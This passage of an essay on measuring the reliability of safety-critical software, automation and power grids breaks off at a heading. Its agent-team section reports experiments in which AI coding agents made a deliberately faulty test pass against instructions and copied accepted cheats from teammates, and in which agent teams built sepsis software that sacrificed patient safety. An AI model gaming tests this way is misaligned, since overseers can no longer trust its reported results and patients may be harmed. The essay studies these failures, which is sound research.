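This starting point is too pessimistic, since it assumes that a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour is as likely as a rate between zero and one. Littlewood and Strigini concede that it is unrealistic, so they also ask what an observer would have to believe before the test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the system has a 50% chance of lasting a million more. In their two examples, the observer already put the chance at 46% or 49.9%, so the test made almost no difference.

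The reason is that the observer expected the system to pass. In the example that starts at 46%, the prior belief implies a 92% chance of passing, so a pass could raise the estimate only slightly. If the observer had instead given the system a 50% chance of surviving the first 1,000 hours and a 25% chance of lasting a million hours beyond them, a pass would have doubled the second figure to 50%. A test is therefore informative when the software might well fail it, but a pass adds little for safety-critical software, which its makers have every reason to expect to survive 1,000 hours.

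The makers' track record does not help much either. If a development method has succeeded in all of *n* similar projects and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. This estimate also assumes that the projects are similar, but Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity between pieces of software.

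About 20 years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their basic message still valid. Faster and cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the longer the test, the more the result depends on the test equipment and on the "oracle", the mechanism that decides whether each output is correct. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, a limit a hundred times stricter than that for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station licensed in the 1990s. Some readers had credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on what anyone can demonstrate. The paper corrected them, explaining that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect.

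### How doubt limits a claim

A test result depends on assumptions that may be wrong. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the testers must detect every failure and that the inputs in later use must have exactly the same distribution as those in the test. Hidden dependencies can also invalidate the result. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a moderately critical program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended.

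Doubts of this kind can matter far more than the number the test produced. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), consider an engineer who claims that a system's chance of failing on demand is at most *y*, and who has a doubt *x* about whether the claim is true. In the worst case, the chance is exactly *y* if the claim is true, and the system fails every time if it is false. The overall chance of failure is therefore at most

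(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

If an engineer is 99% confident that the system will fail at most once in 100,000 demands, then *y* is 0.00001, *x* is 0.01, and the bound is 0.0100099, or about one in 100. Nearly all of the bound comes from the 1% doubt, so a stronger claim held with the same confidence would make no practical difference. To support a bound of one in 1,000 with a claim of one in 10,000, the engineer would need to be 99.91% confident in the claim.

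Assuming that a system fails every time is extreme, and a little successful use rules it out. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, an engineer is 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 2,000 demands. The doubt bound on the chance of failure is about one in 95 before any use and about one in 1,750 after 50 demands without failure. Further use cannot lower it below one in 2,000 unless the engineer also thinks the system might have no faults. The doubt bound therefore matters most for systems that have never had to act, such as an untried emergency stop.

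When engineers cannot show that a system meets a reliability target, they can sometimes show that a less demanding target is enough, as happened in the licensing of Sizewell B. The plant's software-based protection system was originally meant to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because the reactor also had a simpler hardware protection system, for which a stronger reliability claim could be justified. Later tests of the software supported the one-in-1,000 figure with high confidence.

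### Driverless cars

Human drivers have accidents often enough to make the testing problem manageable for cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how much test driving would be needed. At the time, about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

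Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has now driven almost that far. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It compares them with human drivers over the same distance in the same cities:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

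These figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance cannot explain this difference, because if the true expected number were eight or more, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing three or fewer. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study of roughly 50 million miles also found fewer crashes, with 1.28 per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers.

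The evidence about deaths alone is much weaker. Waymo's totals combine them with serious injuries. Even if nobody had died, the rule of three would only put the death rate below 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is about the national average that Kalra and Paddock used. A single death would raise that limit to 1.7. The injury figures suggest that the death rate may well be far lower than for human drivers, but the cars have not yet driven enough miles to show this directly.

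The figures also come from particular conditions. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways. The software has changed too. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that a reliability claim holds only for the version tested, on the same hardware and in the same pattern of use. Applying this rule strictly would mean discarding most of Waymo's record, which seems excessive if each version is a modest improvement on the last. But their argument is a good reason not to assume that the whole record applies to a new version.

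A large fleet is also less informative about failures that affect every car at once, because running a thousand cars for a day provides only one day of evidence about them. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a fault before failing on 29 February 2020. A thousand copies would have built up 35 million hours of good service, and all of them would have failed on the same day.

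### Proof

Daniels and Tudor go further and reject most statistical estimates of software reliability, because software rarely has a constant chance of failing. For example, a program with a 16-bit counter might work 65,535 times and fail the next time. They prefer formal methods, which let engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification.

In nearly 30 years, no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to the industry standard, DO-178B, failed to implement its requirements correctly. The standard relies on disciplined development and checking, and does not require a numerical failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini had criticised this approach because it could not show beforehand that the software was reliable enough. Both the approach and the criticism are defensible, since the software was evidently very reliable in this respect, but it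 took decades of flying to find out.

A proof that software meets its specification does not show that the specification is safe. Such a proof would have succeeded for the software involved in three airliner accidents. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw partly because its software delayed the spoilers and thrust reversers until both main landing gear struts registered weight, as its requirements specified. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, the software was also following its requirements when it pushed the nose down after a sensor had failed.

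Littlewood and Strigini objected to relying on proof because a proof can contain errors and because it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. In 1993 they knew of no software for which proof gave practically complete assurance.

Progress in AI has weakened the first objection. As of 2026, AI systems can write long proofs that a computer checks step by step, so errors in the reasoning are much less likely to survive. This should also make proof affordable for more software and practical to redo whenever the program changes. Formal tools were already saving time before that. In a 2018 trial at the University of Warwick, three methods each found all 48 errors planted in designs for car software. A formal tool made by Tudor's company took 60–80% less time and also found an error that nobody had planted.

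Better proofs do not remove the second objection, because a proof can bring *y* in the doubt bound down to zero but *x* remains. An engineer with a 1% doubt about the specification or the environment can claim only that the failure probability is at most 1%, however rigorous the proof. Such doubts are reasonable. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) concludes that situations the specification leaves out or gets wrong cause far more failures than simple coding errors do. Its example is guidance software that worked on the Ariane 4 rocket but failed catastrophically on the Ariane 5, where its assumptions about the flight no longer held. Similarly, engineers could have proved that Cloudflare's traffic software worked for every file of up to 200 entries, but that proof would not have covered larger files.

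If the same AI system writes the specification and the program, it may build the same misunderstanding into both, and the proof that they match will still succeed. So someone else should check the specification, which is usually shorter than the program. Nobody can yet write a complete specification for an AI agent's own behaviour, so engineers cannot prove that the agent will always behave correctly. They can still prove things about the ordinary software around it, such as a rule that blocks payments above a set amount.

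### A simple second channel

Engineers could also try to reach a very low failure rate by combining two systems, either of which is enough to prevent an accident. This would work well if the two failed independently, but experiments have shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, and testing may not reveal this in time. Butler and Finelli imagine versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran them for 100 years would probably see no joint failure. If they concluded that the versions were independent, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

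Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid the need for independent failures by making the second channel so simple that it may have no faults at all. The argument is as follows:

1. Channel A is complex, and tests show that it fails on a fraction *p* of demands.
2. Channel B is simple, and engineers have analysed it thoroughly. The probability that it nevertheless has a fault is *q*.
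3. If B has no fault, the combined system never fails.
4. If B has a fault, assume the worst, which is that B fails whenever A does. The combined system then fails on a fraction *p* of demands.

The chance of failure is therefore at most *p* × *q*. If *p* is one in 1,000 and *q* is 1%, that is one in 100,000. Establishing *p* requires testing A on 3,000 demands, which is feasible, whereas testing the combined system would require 300,000.

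This gain has limits. The value of *q* is a judgement, and the same misunderstanding could make assessors too optimistic about both channels. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this dependence between beliefs, and show that three estimates are enough for a cautious bound under plausible assumptions. The two channels also need correct requirements. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood apply the method to software that has to meet deadlines, and note that a deadline set too late would make both channels fail. The method also does not reach the most extreme targets. If A fails once in 10,000 demands, a combined failure probability of one in a billion requires 99.999% confidence that B is perfect.

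An emergency stop is a good candidate for channel B because it can be much simpler than the system it stops. Its designers also have to consider the harm caused by unnecessary stops. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to such errors.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Rare failures are easier to study in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, because these models generate their output at random from a range of possibilities. Testers can therefore estimate how likely a query is to produce a harmful answer even if the model has never produced one. A query with a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer is a kind of near miss, but a pass-or-fail test would usually record it as a success.

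*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses near misses to predict failures after release. Testers estimate the probability that each query in a sample will produce the unwanted behaviour. They then apply extreme-value statistics, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, to the highest estimates to forecast how much the maximum will increase with more queries. The rule of three, which uses only the number of failures, does not apply directly because this method uses much more information.

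The method assumes that the probabilities of queries too rare to appear in the sample follow the same trend as those of the worst queries observed. Butler and Finelli criticised a similar extrapolation, because a curve that fits the observable range may not hold beyond it. The paper suggests testing the fit for each forecast and adding estimates of uncertainty. It also expresses the hope that, for many risks, past queries will be representative of future ones. This is more plausible for ordinary customers than for people looking for weaknesses or for an agent that has just received new tools.

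Testers can instead search deliberately for queries that produce the behaviour. The paper points out that such a search may find cases too rare to come up in practice, and may miss others because testers look in the wrong place. Using both methods makes sense because they are likely to miss different cases.

The paper also proposes continuing the measurements after release. If the highest observed probability started to rise, the operator could restrict or stop the model before the failure occurred. This would work best for risks that grow gradually with use. A sudden change in what users ask might cause a failure before anyone had time to respond.

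## Experiments on backups, human supervisors and teams of AI agents

Operators who cannot test a system for long enough often add protections, such as backups, people who supervise the automation, or AI agents that check one another's work. Researchers can test these protections in a laboratory, where they can make failures common enough to observe.

### Separately written programs

To protect a system from software faults, engineers can have several teams each write a version of the same program, then run all the versions at once and use the majority answer. This method, called N-version programming, would work extremely well if the versions failed independently.

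*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads radar data, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

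Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average was about 700 failures per million inputs. But 1,255 inputs caused two or more programs to fail, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. Two inputs caused eight programs to fail at once. The common faults that the researchers analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher cannot explain them.

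Backups were still worth having. Groups of three programs that voted had about 40 failures per million inputs on average, compared with 700 for a single program. Based on the published failure rates, the groups would have had only about one if the programs had failed independently. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the groups' failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

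The main reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that one input in 100 is hard, that each program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input, and that no program fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Two programs fail together on one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often as independence predicts, even though neither author influenced the other. Eckhardt and Lee had published a general model of this effect in 1985. If θ is the chance that a randomly chosen author's program fails on a given input, then over all inputs

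P(two programs both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Independence gives only the first term. The second is the variance of θ, so any difference in difficulty between inputs adds joint failures.

Some of the students' mistakes show what made an input hard. To check whether three points lay on a line, more than one student tested only for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first failed whenever the second did. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds the numbers.

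### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several former students criticized the experiment. They argued that it measured a "casual programming process" on a small problem with too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. About five years after their first results, Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The most recent UCLA study had counted identical faults, but its published papers mentioned no test of whether failures were independent. Counting identical faults is not enough to establish independence, because Knight and Leveson had seen programs fail on the same input through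 faults that looked unrelated.

Their best answer to the critics was a replication. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, studied 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Mark Joseph, another critic, made a stronger objection. He argued that if most versions fail but give different answers, the system produces no wrong answer and so has not failed. Knight and Leveson replied that a program which gives no answer when it should has failed by any normal definition. Their reply holds for an aircraft that needs continuous control, but may not hold for a system that has a safe state. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, two programs controlled the signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed. A disagreement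 delayed trains, and only matching errors were dangerous. A second version may therefore be more useful for deciding when to stop a system than for keeping it running.

The original experiment covered one problem and programs of about 1,000 lines at most, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for all programs. They concluded that engineers should not calculate the reliability of N-version programming as if failures were independent, but they did not conclude that the technique was useless.

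### The same experiment with AI programmers

AI has made extra versions of a program easier to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, using 69 combinations of tool, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed 200 tests. In a million further tests, 429 inputs caused two or more programs to fail, compared with an expected 115.

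Many of the agents had made the same geometric mistake. When asked whether three points fitted inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Three points almost in a line can lie on a very large circle and still fit inside a much smaller one. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs written by tools from several companies.

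Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the 387 came from a single bad program with over 10,000 failures, which two better programs could easily outvote. Voting was much less effective against the shared mistake. About a third of the groups still failed, and the averages imply that nearly all of these failed on roughly 400 inputs each.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found a similar pattern with 12 models and 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Voting among five programs raised the average share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain expected from independence. An identical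 copy, like the backup in British air traffic control, gives no protection against a software fault. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that using different models cannot correct a mistake in the specification they all receive.

### Shared wrong answers

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often the wrong answers matched on questions both had got wrong.

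| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Random choice is a poor baseline because some wrong answers are much more tempting than others, and even people who had never met would often pick the same one. The figures therefore don't show that the models have a common defect. They could partly reflect the questions, as in the 1986 experiment. More accurate models also make fewer mistakes, so they may fail together less often even if a larger share of their mistakes match.

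An operator who uses one model to check another may miss mistakes that both models make, whatever their cause. When Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers, the markers overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct. Polling many models is not a reliable remedy either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it.

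### People watching automation

A human supervisor is a backup that should not share the software's mistakes, but has to be paying attention when the software fails. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while the computer watched the instruments and corrected most malfunctions. The share of malfunctions that the computer caught was constant for some people and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant condition were much worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions that the computer missed. People whose only task was to watch the instruments detected these malfunctions very well in both conditions.

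The earlier report *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on a 24-person experiment with the same method. There were 16 malfunctions every ten minutes, and the automation caught either 9 or 14 of them. People had ten seconds to deal with each of the others. After the first 40 minutes, the group with alternating automation was catching over 80% of these, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. Response times did not differ between the groups, so the constant group was missing malfunctions altogether rather than reacting slowly. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

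Surprisingly, people using automation of constant reliability did no better when it caught 9 of 16 malfunctions than when it caught 14. But *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the whole task by hand. Making automation less reliable is not a solution because, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people may perform worse with an aid than without one if its reliability is below about 70–75%.

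Supervisors may become less attentive on longer shifts even when they have nothing else to do. In a simulated partially automated car, people who had to watch for hazards got worse at spotting them over a 40-minute drive. They also did worse when hazards were harder to monitor. They reported high workload and stress, which suggests that watching a machine that rarely needs help is tiring as well as dull.

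Supervisors outside the laboratory see far fewer failures. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on attention and automation, says that operators tend to trust systems too much when they fail once in 10 million hours. In the 1992 experiment, even the better automation missed 12 malfunctions an hour, 120 million times that rate. People are probably less alert when failures are that rare, but these experiments cannot show by how much. The result for alternating automation suggests that planting harmless test faults might keep supervisors alert, although none of these experiments tested this.

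### Cheating that spreads between agents

The programmers in the 1986 experiment worked separately, so they could not spread mistakes to one another, but AI agents in a team can. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, fixing the designs and predictions in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions told agents not to write code to fit a particular test and to report any task they could not complete. Making the faulty test pass anyway counted as cheating.

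Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier code, and the results depended heavily on what the file contained.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |
| A cheat marked "accepted", with a note that an audit had reversed this | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had, in nearly every case, rejected | 34% |
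| An unmarked cheat and a teammate's warning | 20% |
| A cheat marked "accepted" and a teammate's warning | 82% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the effect of acceptance is too large to come from differences in set-up. Vaid also told agents working alone that code counted as accepted if it passed the visible tests. This alone led 44% of them to cheat, without seeing anyone else do it. Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission. They can also learn from a teammate's cheat how to pass the faulty test, which would explain why even rejected cheats spread. Operators might do better to delete a rejected cheat than to leave it in the file with a label, but Vaid leaves this for future research.

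To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent read the code of six neighbours. After three rounds, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem had risen from 11% to 30% where the honest agents stayed silent, and was 12% where they posted warnings. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

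Cheating carried over more when the same agent continued in the same conversation. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Replacing the agents may therefore be an easy way to contain cheating, provided that the new ones do not read the earlier conversation.

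Separating agents completely would stop cheats from spreading, but it would also stop warnings. In teams with one cheater whose code had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. It would make more sense to keep the agents in contact and accept code only after it has passed hidden tests, as Vaid recommends.

About 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. But another 2026 experiment that Vaid cites found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

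### Who is responsible for the whole system

Agents in a team can also each do their own part properly but leave a danger for someone else to handle. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a project manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible because catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the experiment measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

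Teams tended to sacrifice patient safety. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams' software caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than single agents' software. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the two least capable. But on a second task, which set limiting misinformation against attracting readers, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator could not have predicted a team's behavior on one task from the model's capability or from its result on the other task.

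The proposed explanation is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when several could deal with it. An AI model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete software, whether any had noticed that it was harming patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. In the sepsis task, accounting for these three behaviours reduced the difference between single agents and teams from 24 points to 4 on average across the models. This is suggestive, but agents that tried to fix the software may already have prioritised safety over cost. The model that read the transcripts also had access to the outcome of each run, which may have biased what it recorded. The three behaviours explained less of the difference in the second task.

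The tests of remedies are better evidence, because the researchers changed the teams themselves. They tried the following:

- **Review.** Reviewers had to approve each part of the software. This did not reliably help, even when they had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.
- **Group chat.** This helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall.
- **Responsibility for everyone.** Telling every programmer to fix any safety problem, wherever it came from, did not close the gap on the sepsis task.
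- **A safety lead.** One programmer became responsible for the whole system and could change anyone's code. This often helped, but not with every model.
- **A safety lead and a written safety specification.** This was the most reliable remedy. It brought teams close to single agents in most cases, though it only partly closed the gap for one model on the second task.

Making everyone responsible works better on aircraft carriers than it did here, because any sailor can abort a landing, which is a simple and safe action. The programmers had to choose between two goals and might have had to rewrite a colleague's code. Authority to intervene is probably more useful when people know in advance what to do.

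### From mechanisms to frequencies

Experiments like these are useful for identifying mechanisms because researchers, unlike investigators of real accidents, can change one thing and keep the rest the same. Vaid showed that a label mattered by giving agents the same cheat with and without the label.

Estimating how often catastrophes will happen is a different problem. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, imagine three versions of a program that run once a second and each fail once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same run within an hour is about one in 100 million. If their failures aren't independent, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Narrowing that range would take about as much testing as measuring the whole system's failure rate directly.

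Experiments on people and AI agents have a further difficulty, because the researchers decide how often the trigger occurs. Every problem in Vaid's experiments had a faulty test. If one operator's agents met such a test in one task in ten and another's in one task in 100,000, the first operator would have 10,000 times as many opportunities for an outbreak to start over the same number of tasks, even if agents at both companies copied 94% of the accepted cheats they saw. To estimate the frequency of catastrophes, an operator also needs to know how often a cheat gets past later checks and how much damage it then does. Those figures have to come from systems in use, because nothing in these experiments could injure a patient or bankrupt a company.

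## Records of many failures: how large they are and how they spread

Power grids have some of the best records of failures in real use, because American utilities have had to report large blackouts for decades. The records for cloud computing and stock markets are shorter or less complete.

### Why averages mislead

In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, very large events are rare but far more common than in distributions such as the normal or the exponential. The standard example is a power law, in which the chance that an event is larger than *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α). If α is 1, doubling *x* halves this chance.

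*North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) analyses blackouts between 1984 and 2006. The table scales up its results for the western North American grid to 200 years. The last column shows the results expected if blackout sizes followed an exponential distribution, with the same number of blackouts and the same average size, about 1,500 megawatts (MW).

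| Power lost | Blackouts in 200 years, from the record | Blackouts in 200 years, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 MW | 810 | 810 |
| Over 500 MW | 441 | 609 |
| Over 1,000 MW | 243 | 426 |
| Over 5,000 MW | 45 | 24 |
| Over 10,000 MW | 18 | 0.7 |

The largest blackout in the western record, in August 1996, cut off 30,390 MW and 7.5 million customers. Under the exponential distribution, a blackout of that size would happen once in hundreds of millions of years.

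With a tail this heavy, a few years of data give a poor estimate of the average. Carreras and colleagues calculate that the average blackout size in a single year is within 500 MW of the true average only 15% of the time. In two years out of three, the year's average is below 1,000 MW, so someone who looked at a typical year would greatly underestimate the size of blackouts. Even a ten-year average is within 500 MW of the true one only about half the time.

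The few large blackouts also cause most of the damage. If cost is proportional to the power lost, western blackouts of over 1,000 MW cost nearly three times as much in total as those between 100 and 1,000 MW. Carreras and colleagues prefer an estimate of about twelve times, which assumes larger blackouts also last longer. That assumption is doubtful, because Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009), in *Large Blackouts in North America*, found no significant correlation between size and duration in the same national records.

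### How well a power law fits

Hines and colleagues found that a power law with α of about 1.2 fitted North American blackouts above roughly 1,000 MW well, and far better than a Weibull distribution (which includes the exponential as a special case). Carreras and colleagues estimated α at 0.98 for the western grid and 0.82 for the eastern one. The western data passed their test of fit, but the eastern data on lost power did not, a result they attributed to a shortage of large blackouts. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) lists similar findings from Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China.

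The difference between 0.8 and 1.2 matters because a power law has a finite average only if α is above 1. At exactly 1, blackouts between 1,000 and 2,000 MW add as much to the total loss as those between 2,000 and 4,000 MW, and the same is true of every further doubling. Blackouts on a real grid have a maximum size, so the average loss is finite, but when α is near 1 the average depends heavily on that maximum.

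The records cannot show how likely blackouts near the maximum possible size are. Hines and colleagues extended their fitted line to estimate that the worst North American blackout in 100 years would cut off 186,000 MW, three times as much as the August 2003 blackout, which affected 50 million people. But no recorded blackout has covered all or nearly all of an interconnected grid, and Carreras and colleagues point out that such blackouts may be merely rare or may be extremely unlikely. The evidence for a heavy tail is strong over the range of observed sizes, but the 186,000 MW estimate is much less certain.

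### A simple model of cascades

Most of the largest blackouts that storms and other natural disasters don't explain are cascades, sequences in which each failure causes further failures. When a power line fails, for example, its current moves to other lines and may overload them. The simplest model of this is a *branching process*, in which each failure causes *m* others on average. One initial failure then causes *m* failures directly, *m*² at the next step, and so on. If *m* is below 1, the expected total is

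1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*).

| *m* | Expected total failures |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

If *m* is above 1, some cascades go on until the system runs out of parts that can fail.

Near *m* = 1, most cascades are still small. Suppose that *m* is 0.99 and that the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution. About half of all cascades then stop after one or two failures, although the average size is 100. Cascade sizes follow a power law up to roughly ten thousand failures, above which frequency falls much faster with size. An operator who had seen only a few dozen cascades could easily conclude that the system was safe.

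The model can also help in deciding where to spend money. Quality control mostly reduces the number of initial failures, and halving that number halves the expected damage. Containment reduces *m*, and lowering *m* from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the expected damage by nine-tenths.

Real cascades are less regular. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric in utility line outage data*, grouped 10,942 line outages from one North American utility into 6,687 cascades. An outage more than an hour after the previous one started a new cascade, and outages less than a minute apart counted as one step. The fitted distribution implies that 17% of cascades continued to a second step, 38% of those continued to a third, and 52% of those that reached a third continued to a fourth. A single constant *m* would therefore underestimate how often a cascade becomes long once it has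 started. A plausible reason for the rising percentages is that each lost line leaves the rest of the grid with less spare capacity.

During storms, 3.7% of cascades had ten or more steps, compared with 0.4% at other times. Some of this difference may come from the method, because unrelated line outages every half hour during a storm would look like one long cascade.

Measuring how outages spread is still useful, because it takes much less time than measuring the average size of a blackout. Dobson estimates that about 1,000 cascades are enough to find the chance of a very long one to within a factor of 1.5, if the fitted pattern holds. Ren and Dobson (2008) earlier used nine years of outages on about 200 lines to predict the distribution of the total number of lines lost, in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*. Neither method directly predicts how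 many customers lose power.

### Whether grids drive themselves towards the edge

A branching process produces a power law only when *m* is close to 1. Carreras, Dobson and Newman have argued that grids move towards this value by themselves, a process physicists call *self-organised criticality*. Growing demand and pressure to use equipment fully reduce spare capacity until a large blackout prompts utilities to add more. The grid then settles near the point where cascades can just sustain themselves.

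If this is right, measures that prevent small blackouts can sometimes make large ones more likely after a delay, as Carreras and colleagues warn. For instance, a utility that has fewer small blackouts might run its lines closer to their limits.

The direct evidence is weak. If past blackouts influence later ones, the series of blackouts should have a long memory, which researchers measure with the Hurst exponent. A value of 0.5 means no memory. Carreras and colleagues found 0.60 for power lost in the eastern grid and 0.46 in the western one, and described the western result as inconclusive. Hines and colleagues found that large blackouts did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006, even after adjusting for growing demand. This could be because utilities offset each improvement by running the grid harder, or because the improvements had little effect.

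Other mechanisms can produce the same pattern of sizes. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) attributes it to city populations, which also follow a power law. When a cascade splits a grid into pieces, the number of people who lose power depends mainly on the largest city in the piece that fails. The paper adds that models of self-organised criticality correspond to an α of 0.5. A branching process at *m* = 1 gives the same value, and the American data are well above it. The comparison with the branching model is inexact because that model counts failed components, not lost power or customers. Even so, a power law in blackout sizes does not prove that a grid is at its critical point.

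In some simulations, a cascade either stops almost at once or takes down a large part of the grid, so blackout sizes do not follow a power law. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2020) tries to reconcile this result with the power law, and examines how the distribution changes with the spare capacity of the lines and the rules by which overloaded lines fail. A planner can accept that large blackouts are more common than an exponential distribution would predict without choosing between these explanations, but the choice matters more for predicting whether a safety measure will last.

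### The Iberian blackout

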